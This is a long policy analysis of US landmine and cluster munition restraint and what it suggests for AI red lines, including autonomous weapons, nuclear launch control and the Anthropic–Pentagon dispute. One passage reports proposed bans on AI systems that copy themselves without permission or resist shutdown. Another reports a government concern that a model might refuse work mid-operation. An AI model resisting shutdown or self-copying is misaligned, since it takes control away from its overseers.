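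Campaigners used what he calls grafting, attaching a new demand to a rule that governments already accept. Armies already accepted that they must not attack civilians, so campaigners argued that mines could not be used without breaking this rule. They also reversed the burden of proof. At first, campaigners had to show that mines were unnecessary, but in time generals had to show that mines were worth the harm.

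The American record supports the point that the burden of proof falls on those who want to keep a stigmatised weapon. Few people ask a defence department to prove that machine guns are useful, but government auditors asked in 2002 what mines had achieved in the Gulf War, and a reporter asked in 2020 when American troops had last suffered for lack of them. The Pentagon could not document an answer to either question.

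But Price's argument cannot explain the first American steps, because a widespread stigma had not had time to form. President George H. W. Bush signed the export moratorium in October 1992, the same month that the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition at the centre of the movement, formed. A few legislators who disapproved of mines, as Senator Leahy plainly did, could have produced that law.

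The minefields around the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba support his argument better. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the United States laid about 50,000 antipersonnel and antivehicle mines along the perimeter, beginning in 1961, and cleared them in 1999. Mines are easier to justify on a guarded perimeter facing a hostile government than in most places, because nobody plans to advance across it and sentries can keep civilians out. Amended Protocol II would have allowed the United States to keep the minefields if they were properly marked and watched.

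Clinton's 1996 policy had ruled out persistent antipersonnel mines everywhere except Korea, partly because of the campaign to ban landmines. But Cuba had also become a much weaker opponent since losing Soviet support, so the United States gave up little by clearing its mines at Guantánamo Bay. It did not give up mines in Korea, where its generals still expected an invasion.

### Mines and cluster munitions in the same wars

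In Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq between 1999 and 2003, American forces and their allies released about 2.3 million submunitions. Over the same years the United States acknowledged using one antipersonnel mine. Legislation does not explain the difference, since no law in force restricted American use of either weapon. Lack of military need is also a poor explanation, at least for Kosovo, where NATO badly wanted to stop Serbian tanks and the Gator mine system was designed to do that.

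The low military value of mines explains US restraint in Iraq better than in Kosovo. An army advancing quickly on Baghdad had little use for minefields that it might have to cross itself. But NATO had no ground troops fighting inside Kosovo during the bombing, so the fear that had kept mines in storage in 1991 mostly did not apply. Peacekeepers and refugees would enter the province later, but Gator mines can destroy themselves within hours or days.

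For Kosovo, the remaining explanations are the needs of allies and stigma. Nearly every NATO member had signed the Mine Ban Treaty, and the alliance made decisions about the war together. An American commander who scattered mines would have caused a dispute within NATO during a campaign that several governments found hard to defend at home. None of those allies had yet banned cluster bombs, and two of them dropped cluster bombs themselves. The American decision to use cluster bombs but not mines closely fits the needs of allies. It also fits stigma, because mines were the weapon that campaigners had spent seven years condemning.

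The White House order of May 1999 to stop cluster bombing is a clearer test of whether stigma caused restraint. No treaty then covered cluster bombs, and the air force still found them useful. Allied pressure is an unlikely reason, since British aircraft went on dropping them. The obvious remaining cause is the reaction to the civilian deaths in Nis.

Even here, officials may have acted more from fear of losing support for the war than from disapproval of the weapon. The White House did not announce the order, and American aircraft dropped cluster bombs on Afghanistan two years later. A lasting stigma should have made the decision to use them again harder than it appears to have been.

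After 2003, American use of the two weapons became more similar. American forces almost stopped using cluster munitions five years before the Convention on Cluster Munitions existed. The convention, unlike the mine treaty, then expressly allowed its members to fight beside states that use the banned weapon. If allied needs had been the main cause of restraint, American commanders should have felt freer to fire cluster munitions than to lay mines. They did neither, apart from the strike in Yemen in 2009. Guided bombs and an enemy who lived among civilians probably explain the restraint in those years better than anything in the treaties.

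Diplomats treated the two bans differently for longer. The United States abstained on the annual UN resolution supporting the Mine Ban Treaty every year from 1998 to 2021, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden each made joining that treaty a goal. No president did so for the cluster munition convention, and in December 2025 the United States voted against the resolution supporting it. An abstention is a small concession, but it suggests American officials thought open opposition to the mine ban would look worse.

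### Unused permission and the transfers to Ukraine

The Pentagon bought no mines under the 2020 policy and thought it already had enough. There is no sign that any official wanted more but held back for fear of criticism, so there is no evidence that stigma explains the lack of purchases.

Officials also had war with a great power in mind. Victorino Mercado, who presented the policy, linked it to "the return to great power competition", and Abramson notes that other documents indicated it was not a response to Iran. Yet American aircraft most likely scattered mines in Iran six years later, within a month of the start of a war. The apparent target, mobile missile launchers leaving an underground base by road, suited the weapon well. If the mines have been identified correctly, a suitable target was enough to end a long period in which the United States had not used scatterable mines.

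The reports from Iran do not rule out stigma. If American crews loaded only antivehicle mines, they may have done so to stay outside the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an antipersonnel mine, which would mean the treaty affected the attack. But they may equally have chosen those mines because they wanted to stop trucks.

The transfers to Ukraine are harder to reconcile with a strong stigma. The Biden administration believed in restraint more than most administrations, but it sent both cluster munitions and landmines once Ukraine ran short of ammunition and troops.

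The Biden administration became less cautious about the Mine Ban Treaty during the war in Ukraine. In June 2022 American officials explained that the Claymore mines they had supplied to Ukraine were fired by an operator, as the treaty allows, although the United States was not bound by that standard. In November 2024 the administration sent Ukraine antipersonnel mines that the treaty forbids Ukraine to have.

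Stigma may have affected the timing. The United States sent Ukraine cluster shells more than sixteen months after the Russian invasion, and antipersonnel mines, which are more widely condemned, another sixteen months later. But the shell shortage became critical in 2023, which is enough to explain why cluster munitions went first.

All but one of the other explanations also fit the transfers to Ukraine poorly. The administration thought the cluster shells useful, Biden waived Congress's export limit, and allied objections did not stop the shipments. The exception is lack of occasion. These weapons had been built for large wars of trenches and artillery, and the restraint on transfers ended when a friendly state was losing ground in one.

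It is still unclear whether stigma restrained production, because the companies that gave up mines in the 1990s and cluster bombs in 2016 had little business left to lose. The Army's plan to have XM1208 cluster shells made in the United States is a better test, because large contractors that decline to bid will be giving up substantial revenue. If they do compete for the work, the pledges of the 1990s will look more like business decisions about a product in decline.

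### Whether a treaty can restrain a great power outside it

The mine ban is one of a group of treaties that other governments wrote after the Cold War without the United States, China, India and Russia, and often against their opposition. Scholars disagree about whether such treaties can change the behaviour of the states that matter most. *Norms Without the Great Powers* (Birdsall, 2018), a review of a 2017 book by the political scientist Adam Bower, presents the question as whether these treaties are worthwhile endeavours or weak, misguided efforts.

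Bower is more hopeful. His earlier article, *Norms without the great powers* (2015), sets out the idea of "nested social structures", in which a treaty is a small society with its own rules inside the larger society of states. Governments outside the treaty still trade, negotiate and fight wars with its members, and in those dealings they have to answer for falling short of its rules, even if they reject the treaty.

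In *Entrapping Gulliver*, Bower asks why the Obama administration adopted nearly the whole ban in 2014 although the military had long opposed it. He attributes this to rhetorical entrapment, in which critics use the gap between a government's words and its actions to force it to change policy. Campaigners and sympathetic politicians draw officials into an argument about harm to civilians. Officials try to reduce the criticism by accepting part of the argument but still refuse the treaty. Each concession becomes a promise that critics can hold them to in the next round. Officials also have to act on these promises, so they look for alternative weapons and change doctrine and purchasing, which leaves later officials with fewer choices.

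Much of the record from 1994 to 2014 fits the view that stigma restrained the United States. After Clinton called for the elimination of antipersonnel mines, officials who defended them had to explain why the United States was not approaching its own goal. Bush rejected the treaty but accepted that mines that stay live for decades were wrong. The Army removed the victim-triggered mode from Spider, its remote-controlled replacement for mines, while the rules still allowed that mode. An Army project manager later said that national policy was leading the service away from mines.

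Entrapment can work without changing anyone's mind, and the generals apparently still valued mines. In March 2014 General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called antipersonnel mines "an important tool in the arsenal", in a statement quoted by the Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative research institute critical of the ban. When the Pentagon supported Obama's promise in June to make no more of them, the Stimson Center (2014) took this as a sign of "evolved thinking" in the Pentagon about how useful mines were. That is hard to believe, given Dempsey's remark less than four months earlier. The promise left every working mine in the stockpile, so the military could support it without giving up anything it had.

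Later events have weakened Bower's argument. He describes the outcome as "the effective abandonment of AP mines", but American policies in 2020 and 2025 allowed their use again, and in 2024 the government gave some away for use in battle. The accumulated promises did not bind the next president. The effect on supply has lasted, since a president who wants working mines after the old batteries expire must find the money and a manufacturer. However, production originally stopped because stockpiles were full, so entrapment can explain only why it did not resume.

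Entrapment also works only if officials mind being caught in a contradiction. Glanville argues in *The limits of rhetorical entrapment in a post-truth age* that shaming will achieve little where governments can use post-truth tactics to deflect it. Shaming can also fail when officials do not lie. After Admiral Cooper condemned Iran's cluster munitions in March 2026, Human Rights Watch pointed out that his statement contradicted American policy, but the Pentagon kept both the policy and its contract for new shells.

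Luke Glanville suggests presenting compliance to reluctant states as an opportunity. The Biden administration received some encouragement of this kind when it announced its 2022 policy at a Mine Ban Treaty meeting in Geneva. Colombia, which held the treaty's presidency, and ten other members, including Australia, Germany and Britain, warmly welcomed the policy, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. Such praise is pleasant for a government that already wants to comply, but it did not stop the administration from sending mines to Ukraine two years later.

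In *The Ottawa Convention Banning Landmines, the Role of International Non-Governmental Organizations* (2000), the law professor Kenneth Anderson disputes the view, held by many activists and diplomats, that the role of campaign groups in Ottawa was a democratic advance, a law made "from below". He argues that no democratic process exists at the global level, and that the treaty was a step in the rise of transnational elites at the expense of democratic processes, which he says have to be local. Beier, in *'Emailed applications are preferred'*, raises a similar doubt with a small example. Advertisements for jobs in mine action asked for applications by email, which favoured candidates from relatively privileged places and left out people whom the movement claimed to speak for.

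Anderson's criticism is about legitimacy, and an elite norm can still restrain governments. But if he is right, American voters may not have felt the stigma strongly. Officials changed the policies easily, which is consistent with that. A deputy defence secretary dropped the cluster munition deadline in 2017 with one memorandum, and the House twice voted by large margins to let cluster shells go to Ukraine.

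Anderson's argument fits the early period less well. Congress passed the export moratorium in 1992, before there was any treaty, and renewed it repeatedly. By his own standard, this was a democratic and local decision. The later relaxations came mostly from appointed officials, who were no closer to the voters than the campaigners were.

In *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*, written as the Mine Ban Treaty came into force, Ken Rutherford compared the mine ban with the Hague conference of 1899, which called for bans on chemical gases and on bullets that expand inside the body (dum-dums). In both cases many major powers withheld their support, and the negotiators decided by majority vote and finished quickly. Rutherford asked whether such negotiations could be a model for future bans.

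The comparison is less encouraging now than it may have seemed then. Armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War from 1915, yet governments agreed on a new ban in 1925, and gas became one of the most strongly condemned weapons of the century. Heavy use in one war does not necessarily destroy a norm. The war in Ukraine has put the mine ban under a similar strain, and it is too early to know whether the outcome will be similar.

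Members of the treaty have at least defended it against one another. When Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, Austria, France, Norway, Britain and several other states wrote to the UN Secretary-General, according to Responsible Statecraft, which adds that negotiators in 1997 had firmly rejected a proposal to allow suspension in a war against a state outside the treaty. Those governments could cite a text that Ukraine had accepted, but they could only express disapproval of the United States, which supplied some of the mines and had never joined. Bower's theory relies heavily on such disapproval, which did not prevent the transfer in 2024.

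### Russia, China and India

Like the United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither ban. Russia has shown the least restraint of the four. It has laid antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine and fired cluster munitions there throughout the war. India laid mines along its border with Pakistan during the military standoff of 2001 and 2002, soon after the Mine Ban Treaty came into force. China has fought no large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so its recent conduct is poor evidence of restraint.

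On this evidence, states that stay outside the treaties do not all behave alike. They have mostly used mines when they saw a military need, but the American record looks restrained beside Russia's. Politics may explain part of the difference. The United States fights alongside governments that have joined the bans, its legislature has restricted exports, and its press and campaign groups investigate its strikes. The Russian government faces much less of this pressure.

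Part of the difference, however, comes from the kind of war each country has fought. Russian troops in Ukraine have spent long periods defending fixed lines, where mines are most useful. American troops in Iraq in 2003 were attacking, and they fired cluster munitions heavily. No American army since 1991 has had to hold a long front against a comparable enemy. Until one does, nobody can say how much of the contrast with Russia is due to stigma and how much to the wars the United States happened to fight.

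The four countries look more alike on exports, since the known trade in antipersonnel mines had almost stopped everywhere by 1997. Campaigners could credit stigma for this, but buyers were also disappearing as governments prepared to join the ban. The shrinking market would have reduced Russian and Chinese sales whatever the two governments thought of mines.

### What officials' justifications show

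American officials have defended landmines and cluster munitions mainly by arguing that the American versions are safe. The Bush administration promoted mines that switch themselves off, which the Heritage Foundation calls "smart" mines. Since 2020, officials and manufacturers have quoted low failure rates for American mines, the cluster shells sent to Ukraine, and the new XM1208 shell.

These claims are a sign of stigma in one respect. Ordinary artillery shells also fail to explode sometimes, but governments seldom feel they have to publish a failure rate when they give them to an ally. By quoting rates for mines and cluster munitions, officials accept that explosives which kill civilians after a battle are a special problem and that the public expects an answer. The Pentagon also accepted this in its 2008 policy, which, as Human Rights Watch points out, called cluster munitions with a dud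 rate above 1 percent "unreliable".

The United States could also use the same claims to avoid the stigma. If mines are unacceptable because they persist, then mines with a timer are acceptable, and the United States owned about ten million of those. The argument shifts disapproval from mines in general to older or cheaper ones, which other countries are more likely to have.

One way to tell sincere standards from convenient ones is to look at what officials did when a standard became expensive.

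| Standard | Cost of keeping it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No persistent antipersonnel mines after 2010 | Low, since commanders had avoided them in 1991 | Every later administration kept it |
| No cluster munitions above a 1 percent dud rate after 2018 | Almost the whole stockpile | The Pentagon cancelled the deadline in 2017 |
| No exports of cluster munitions above 1 percent | Low until Ukraine ran short of shells | Biden waived it in 2023 |
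| No new antipersonnel mines | Low while the old ones still work | Trump lifted it in 2020 and 2025; the Pentagon bought none under the 2020 policy |

Officials kept the standard that required them to give up little, and dropped or waived the cluster munition limits when keeping them would have meant losing weapons they wanted. The standards were still more than a pretence, since the government destroyed millions of persistent mines, paid for remote-controlled replacements and bought Swedish shells that the cluster munition convention allows. But it did not publish the tests behind its most important claims. Abramson notes that critics have long considered such studies unreliable. An administration confident that only six mines in a million stay active had a strong reason to release them.

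Officials also often measured American weapons against treaties that the United States had rejected, a habit that fits stigma better. They did so when defending the Claymores sent to Ukraine and when setting the 2017 rules for buying new cluster munitions. A government that thought the bans had no authority would not need their definitions. The Pentagon may also have had a practical motive, because a shell that the cluster munition convention permits is easier to store in an allied country and to fire beside allied troops.

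Officials have also used the stigma against enemies. In 2022 the Biden administration called its new mine policy "a sharp contrast to Russia's actions in Ukraine", and Cooper's accusation against Iran four years later had a similar purpose. Such accusations work only if the audience already disapproves of the weapon. They are good evidence that American officials thought other people felt the stigma, but much weaker evidence that the officials felt it themselves.

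US officials have said less about their own country's conduct, both after the 2009 Yemen strike and after the reports of mines in Iran. They could easily have defended using mines in Iran, since neither treaty covers antivehicle mines and Bush's officials had openly defended self-destructing mines in 2004. Embarrassment might explain why they didn't, but governments also often refuse to discuss the weapons they use in an ongoing war. In Yemen, the American and Yemeni governments had other reasons to hide the campaign that included the strike.

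## Proposed red lines for AI and the United States response

An AI red line is a proposed absolute limit on a use, behaviour or capability of AI systems. The oldest proposal would ban weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. It came partly from groups that had campaigned against mines and cluster munitions. The United States has again preferred its own rules and voluntary agreements to a treaty.

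### Autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2025

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinated, launched publicly in April 2013. One of its best-known advocates, Jody Williams, had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

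Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it attacks whatever its sensors match to a stored target description. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A remotely operated drone is not autonomous in this sense if its operator decides what to attack, and when and where. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

An antipersonnel mine fits much of this description, since nobody decides to attack the particular person who steps on it. So does the Swedish BONUS shell, whose submunitions search for vehicles after soldiers have fired it. The newer campaign wants to regulate the ability to find a target, the same ability that helps exempt such shells from the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

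The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012, five months before the campaign's launch. It does not cover mines and does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon outright. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person need not approve each strike. Senior officials must review many of the weapons that would select their own targets, before development and again before troops receive them. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Pentagon kept this approach when it revised the directive in January 2023. It can change the directive without asking Congress, as it has done with its rules on mines.

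Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014. American diplomats argued that the existing law of war was sufficient, and in 2018 they submitted a paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomous technology, such as more accurate strikes. Officials had made a similar argument for self-destructing mines. In 2023 the United States launched a non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than fifty states endorsed.

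The United States voted for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, which called for urgent action but did not demand a treaty. In November 2025 it opposed such a resolution for the first time, in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The committee approved the resolution by 156 votes to 5, with Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia also against. A month later the United States first voted against the cluster munition resolution, so both votes may reflect a broader change in how the country treats UN disarmament work.

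### Human control over nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on one narrow limit. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had not made this commitment publicly before. It was already United States policy, since the Pentagon had promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use the weapons.

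Neither government is known to have withdrawn the statement. But it is not a treaty, it provides no way to check compliance, and it does not bind a later president. It also does not rule out AI in the systems that detect an attack and advise a leader how to respond, where a mistake could mislead the leader.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 people had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and two of the most cited AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Former heads of state and a few employees of leading AI companies also signed.

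The call was for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Governments would choose the limits, but the call's organisers suggested several. Some concern what people do with AI, such as giving it control of nuclear weapons, letting it kill without meaningful human control, or using it for mass surveillance. Others concern the systems themselves, such as a ban on releasing any system that could copy itself without permission or that people could not shut down.

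Two days later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a Security Council debate on AI that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over the technology. He did not name the call, and an agreement on red lines would not necessarily need a central authority. The members of the Mine Ban Treaty, for example, enforce it through their own laws. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using AI for verification. The administration was therefore willing to work with other governments against a particular danger, but not to accept international rules for AI in general.

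By late November 2026, a month before the deadline, governments had not agreed on a general set of red lines.

### Anthropic's two sets of limits

Companies have also set their own limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, pledged in 2023 to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for more capable models. It dropped that pledge in a new safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the old pledge, it would have had to stop even if its rivals continued.

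In the same week, Anthropic refused to give up a different set of limits, on how the Pentagon could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current AI systems were not reliable enough for such weapons. He did not call for a permanent ban on them, and said they might one day prove critical to national defence.

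Accounts differ on what the Pentagon intended. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon wanted Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance. In February, the Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Even if that was true, the two sides disagreed about whether a supplier could set limits beyond those in the law.

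On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI, a competitor, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The declaration allowed the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its contractors' work as well as its own. Anthropic challenged it in two courts, which reached opposite results.

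| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law at issue | Section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Result | Declaration struck down, with a permanent injunction | Declaration upheld by two judges to one |

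In the California case, Judge Rita Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude. She objected that the government had used powers outside the disputed contract to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticising it in public (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). She called the measure "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

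The judges in Washington saw the government's motive differently, finding that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term and that the order had no connection to the company's public statements on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority accepted as reasonable the Pentagon's fear that people could die if the model refused to work during an operation. The dissenting judge would have required a malicious motive under this law too.

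The ruling creates a risk for any American company that limits military use of its technology. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the law had traditionally been associated with hostile or compromised suppliers. The government can now use it against an American company whose restrictions conflict with what the military wants to do. Textron, by contrast, stopped making cluster bombs when orders were falling, and the government did not try to make it continue.

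The dispute was unresolved in mid-November. The California injunction and the order upheld in Washington both remained in force, so the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its contracts. Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

### The September accord and the dialogue with China

On 29 September, four days after the Washington ruling, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing an accord with Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures manage risk but do not prohibit any particular use of AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

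Trump and Xi had agreed at the White House a few days earlier to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and to hold a dialogue about "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, later said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also wanted the talks to keep "human judgment firmly in command". But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

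The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency was less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes it as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

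Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is less precise. A single drone strike may not count as a "major" operation, and a human could be "involved" in launching an attack without choosing any of its targets. If Bessent's wording is accurate, the understanding would allow many of the weapons that Stop Killer Robots wants to ban. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

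### The Geneva review conference of November 2026

The Shenzhen meeting took place the same week that members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons were deciding in Geneva whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The members hold a review conference every five years. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

Preparations had gone better than many diplomats expected. On 4 September, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that US and Russian resistance made agreement uncertain. The governmental experts nevertheless reached consensus before the conference on the elements of a possible agreement, but did not settle whether it would be binding. In October the First Committee approved another resolution calling for negotiations, with the support of 163 states.

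Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules and about a dozen against, including Israel, Russia and the United States. The positions of some American allies are less clear. KCLU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) names France and Germany among at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. But Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, lists both countries, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, as preferring a non-binding agreement. The summary also says China was open to a new protocol.

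Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. The United States proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines instead, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). The number of states on each side mattered less than it had in Oslo in 1997, because the Geneva forum works by consensus and any of its 128 members could block a decision.

Russia used that power more aggressively than the United States did. It held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and diplomats told the Guardian that it had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while American delegates looked for wording everyone could accept. The Americans told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week, but hesitated to accept a binding treaty.

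The conference reached a compromise early on Saturday 21 November. A group of governmental experts has two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "elaborate" instead. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the group will also consider which weapons states could prohibit and which they could only regulate.

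Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable. The experts gained a mandate to produce a text, and the United States did not get its five years or a guarantee that the result would be voluntary. But the group must work by consensus, so the United States or Russia can still stop it from recommending a treaty.

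Critics of the outcome also point to how quickly the weapons are spreading. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), a shorter version of the same agency report, adds that armies have not yet deployed them widely. Both statements are hard to check because public evidence often does not show how much a human was involved in a particular attack.

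KCLU's report compared the American position with the country's record on landmines, noting that the United States had stayed outside the Mine Ban Treaty but "did, over time, stop deploying them and reduce its stockpiles". That was a fair summary until the United States sent mines to Ukraine in 2024 and Hegseth issued his memorandum a year later.

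## How far the record could carry over to AI red lines

Supporters of AI red lines who cite the landmine ban hope that a treaty could restrain the United States even if it never joined. The American record offers some support for this, but only under the six conditions below, which are untested inferences from the history of two weapons in one country. Several conditions usually occurred together, so the record can't show which were necessary.

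### Six conditions that favoured restraint

The victims of these weapons were visible. Photographs of people who had lost limbs helped make mines a public issue in the 1990s, and the White House stopped American cluster bombing over Kosovo within days of the deaths in Nis. The military also expected little from the weapons it gave up most easily. Commanders left persistent mines in storage in 1991 but fired cluster munitions heavily in Iraq in 2003.

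Promises were easier to keep when substitutes existed. Guided bombs could replace many cluster bombs, but Clinton's pledge to join the Mine Ban Treaty depended on alternatives that were unfinished when he left office. Cluster munitions had few producers, so Textron could end American production by itself in 2016. Allies that had joined the treaties could make the weapons inconvenient for the United States, as Norway did with the American shells stored on its territory. Outsiders could detect violations because mines and bomblets leave pieces that a specialist can identify from a photograph.

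Blinding lasers are a useful check on this list. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, compare the campaigns against these lasers, antipersonnel mines and autonomous weapons. In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before armies had used them widely. The United States at first opposed the ban. It became a leading supporter after adopting its own policy of not using the weapon and insisting on a narrow text that excluded accidental injuries. There were few victims to photograph, but anyone could imagine going blind, and armies saw little need for the weapon. Low military value may matter more than visible victims.

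### Three proposed limits

The table applies the six conditions to three AI limits. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence discussed below it.

| Condition | AI authority over nuclear launch | Autonomous weapons that target people | Training systems beyond a set level of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Partly met: Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what the weapon does, but no AI launch has killed anyone | Partly met: people are reportedly dying, but their wounds do not show whether a human chose them | Not met: the most feared harm has not happened and could take many forms |
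| Modest military value | Mostly met: leaders want to keep the decision, though automation might make threats more credible | Not met: the weapons can keep fighting after losing contact with an operator | Not met: governments expect military and economic power from the most capable systems |
| Available substitutes | Met: human commanders already do the job | Partly met: remotely operated drones can do much of the work while the signal lasts | Partly met: weaker models serve many purposes but give no lead over a rival |
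| Few producers | Met: only nine states have nuclear weapons, and they control their own launch systems | Not met: many manufacturers can add the software to ordinary drones | Met for now: few companies can afford the largest training runs |
| Allies bound by treaty | Not met: no treaty sets this limit | Not met: many allies want rules, but none bind them yet | Not met: no treaty sets this limit, and national AI laws mostly take another approach |
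| Violations outsiders can detect | Not met: the software would be inside some of a state's most secret systems | Rarely met: the weapon can look just like a remotely operated one | Partly met: outsiders can find very large data centres but cannot see what a model can do |

AI authority over nuclear launch is the practice most likely to attract a strong stigma. Presidents have their own reasons to keep the decision, and the United States and China have already affirmed human control. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls nuclear command "the clearest red line" and supports a binding ban. But crossing that line still has some appeal. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) found some evidence, even among policymakers, that automated launch systems could make nuclear threats more credible. It also found that such threats have strategic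 drawbacks, and suggested that moral objections to letting a computer decide might deter states from adopting these systems.

It would be hard to tell when an AI system's advice had in effect become the decision. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a Pentagon strategy for linking American forces, in which AI sorts incoming information to speed up commanders' decisions. One of the strategy's five priorities is to bring nuclear command and communications into the same effort. A president could still formally decide whether to launch but have only minutes to act on an AI system's account of an attack. A stigma against machines that launch missiles would probably not extend to this arrangement.

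Autonomous weapons fit the conditions worse than mines did, mainly because armies want them more than the American military ever wanted antipersonnel mines after 1991. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, writes that they are attractive because they can work where a drone would lose its operator's signal, make up for a shortage of soldiers, and be cheap enough to lose. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, concludes that innovation, military advantage and great power status appear to matter most in the debate.

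The victims of autonomous weapons are also harder to use as evidence. Rosert and Sauer point out that mines typically tear off limbs, while autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury and may look the same from the outside as remotely operated ones. A 2026 strike on Iran shows the difficulty, although the weapon was not autonomous. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab on 28 February. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. Citing a Military Times investigation, the paper says the likely cause was that Maven, an AI system the Pentagon uses for targeting, relied on old data that classed the school as a military site. Photographs of wreckage can identify a Tomahawk, as they did at al-Majala, but they can't show what software helped choose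 its target.

A limit on training would at least apply to a small industry that needs large buildings. Most detailed proposals limit the computing power used for training, because capability is difficult to measure. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI systems even under a computing limit. A developer could therefore comply with the limit and still cross the capability line that the limit was meant to protect.

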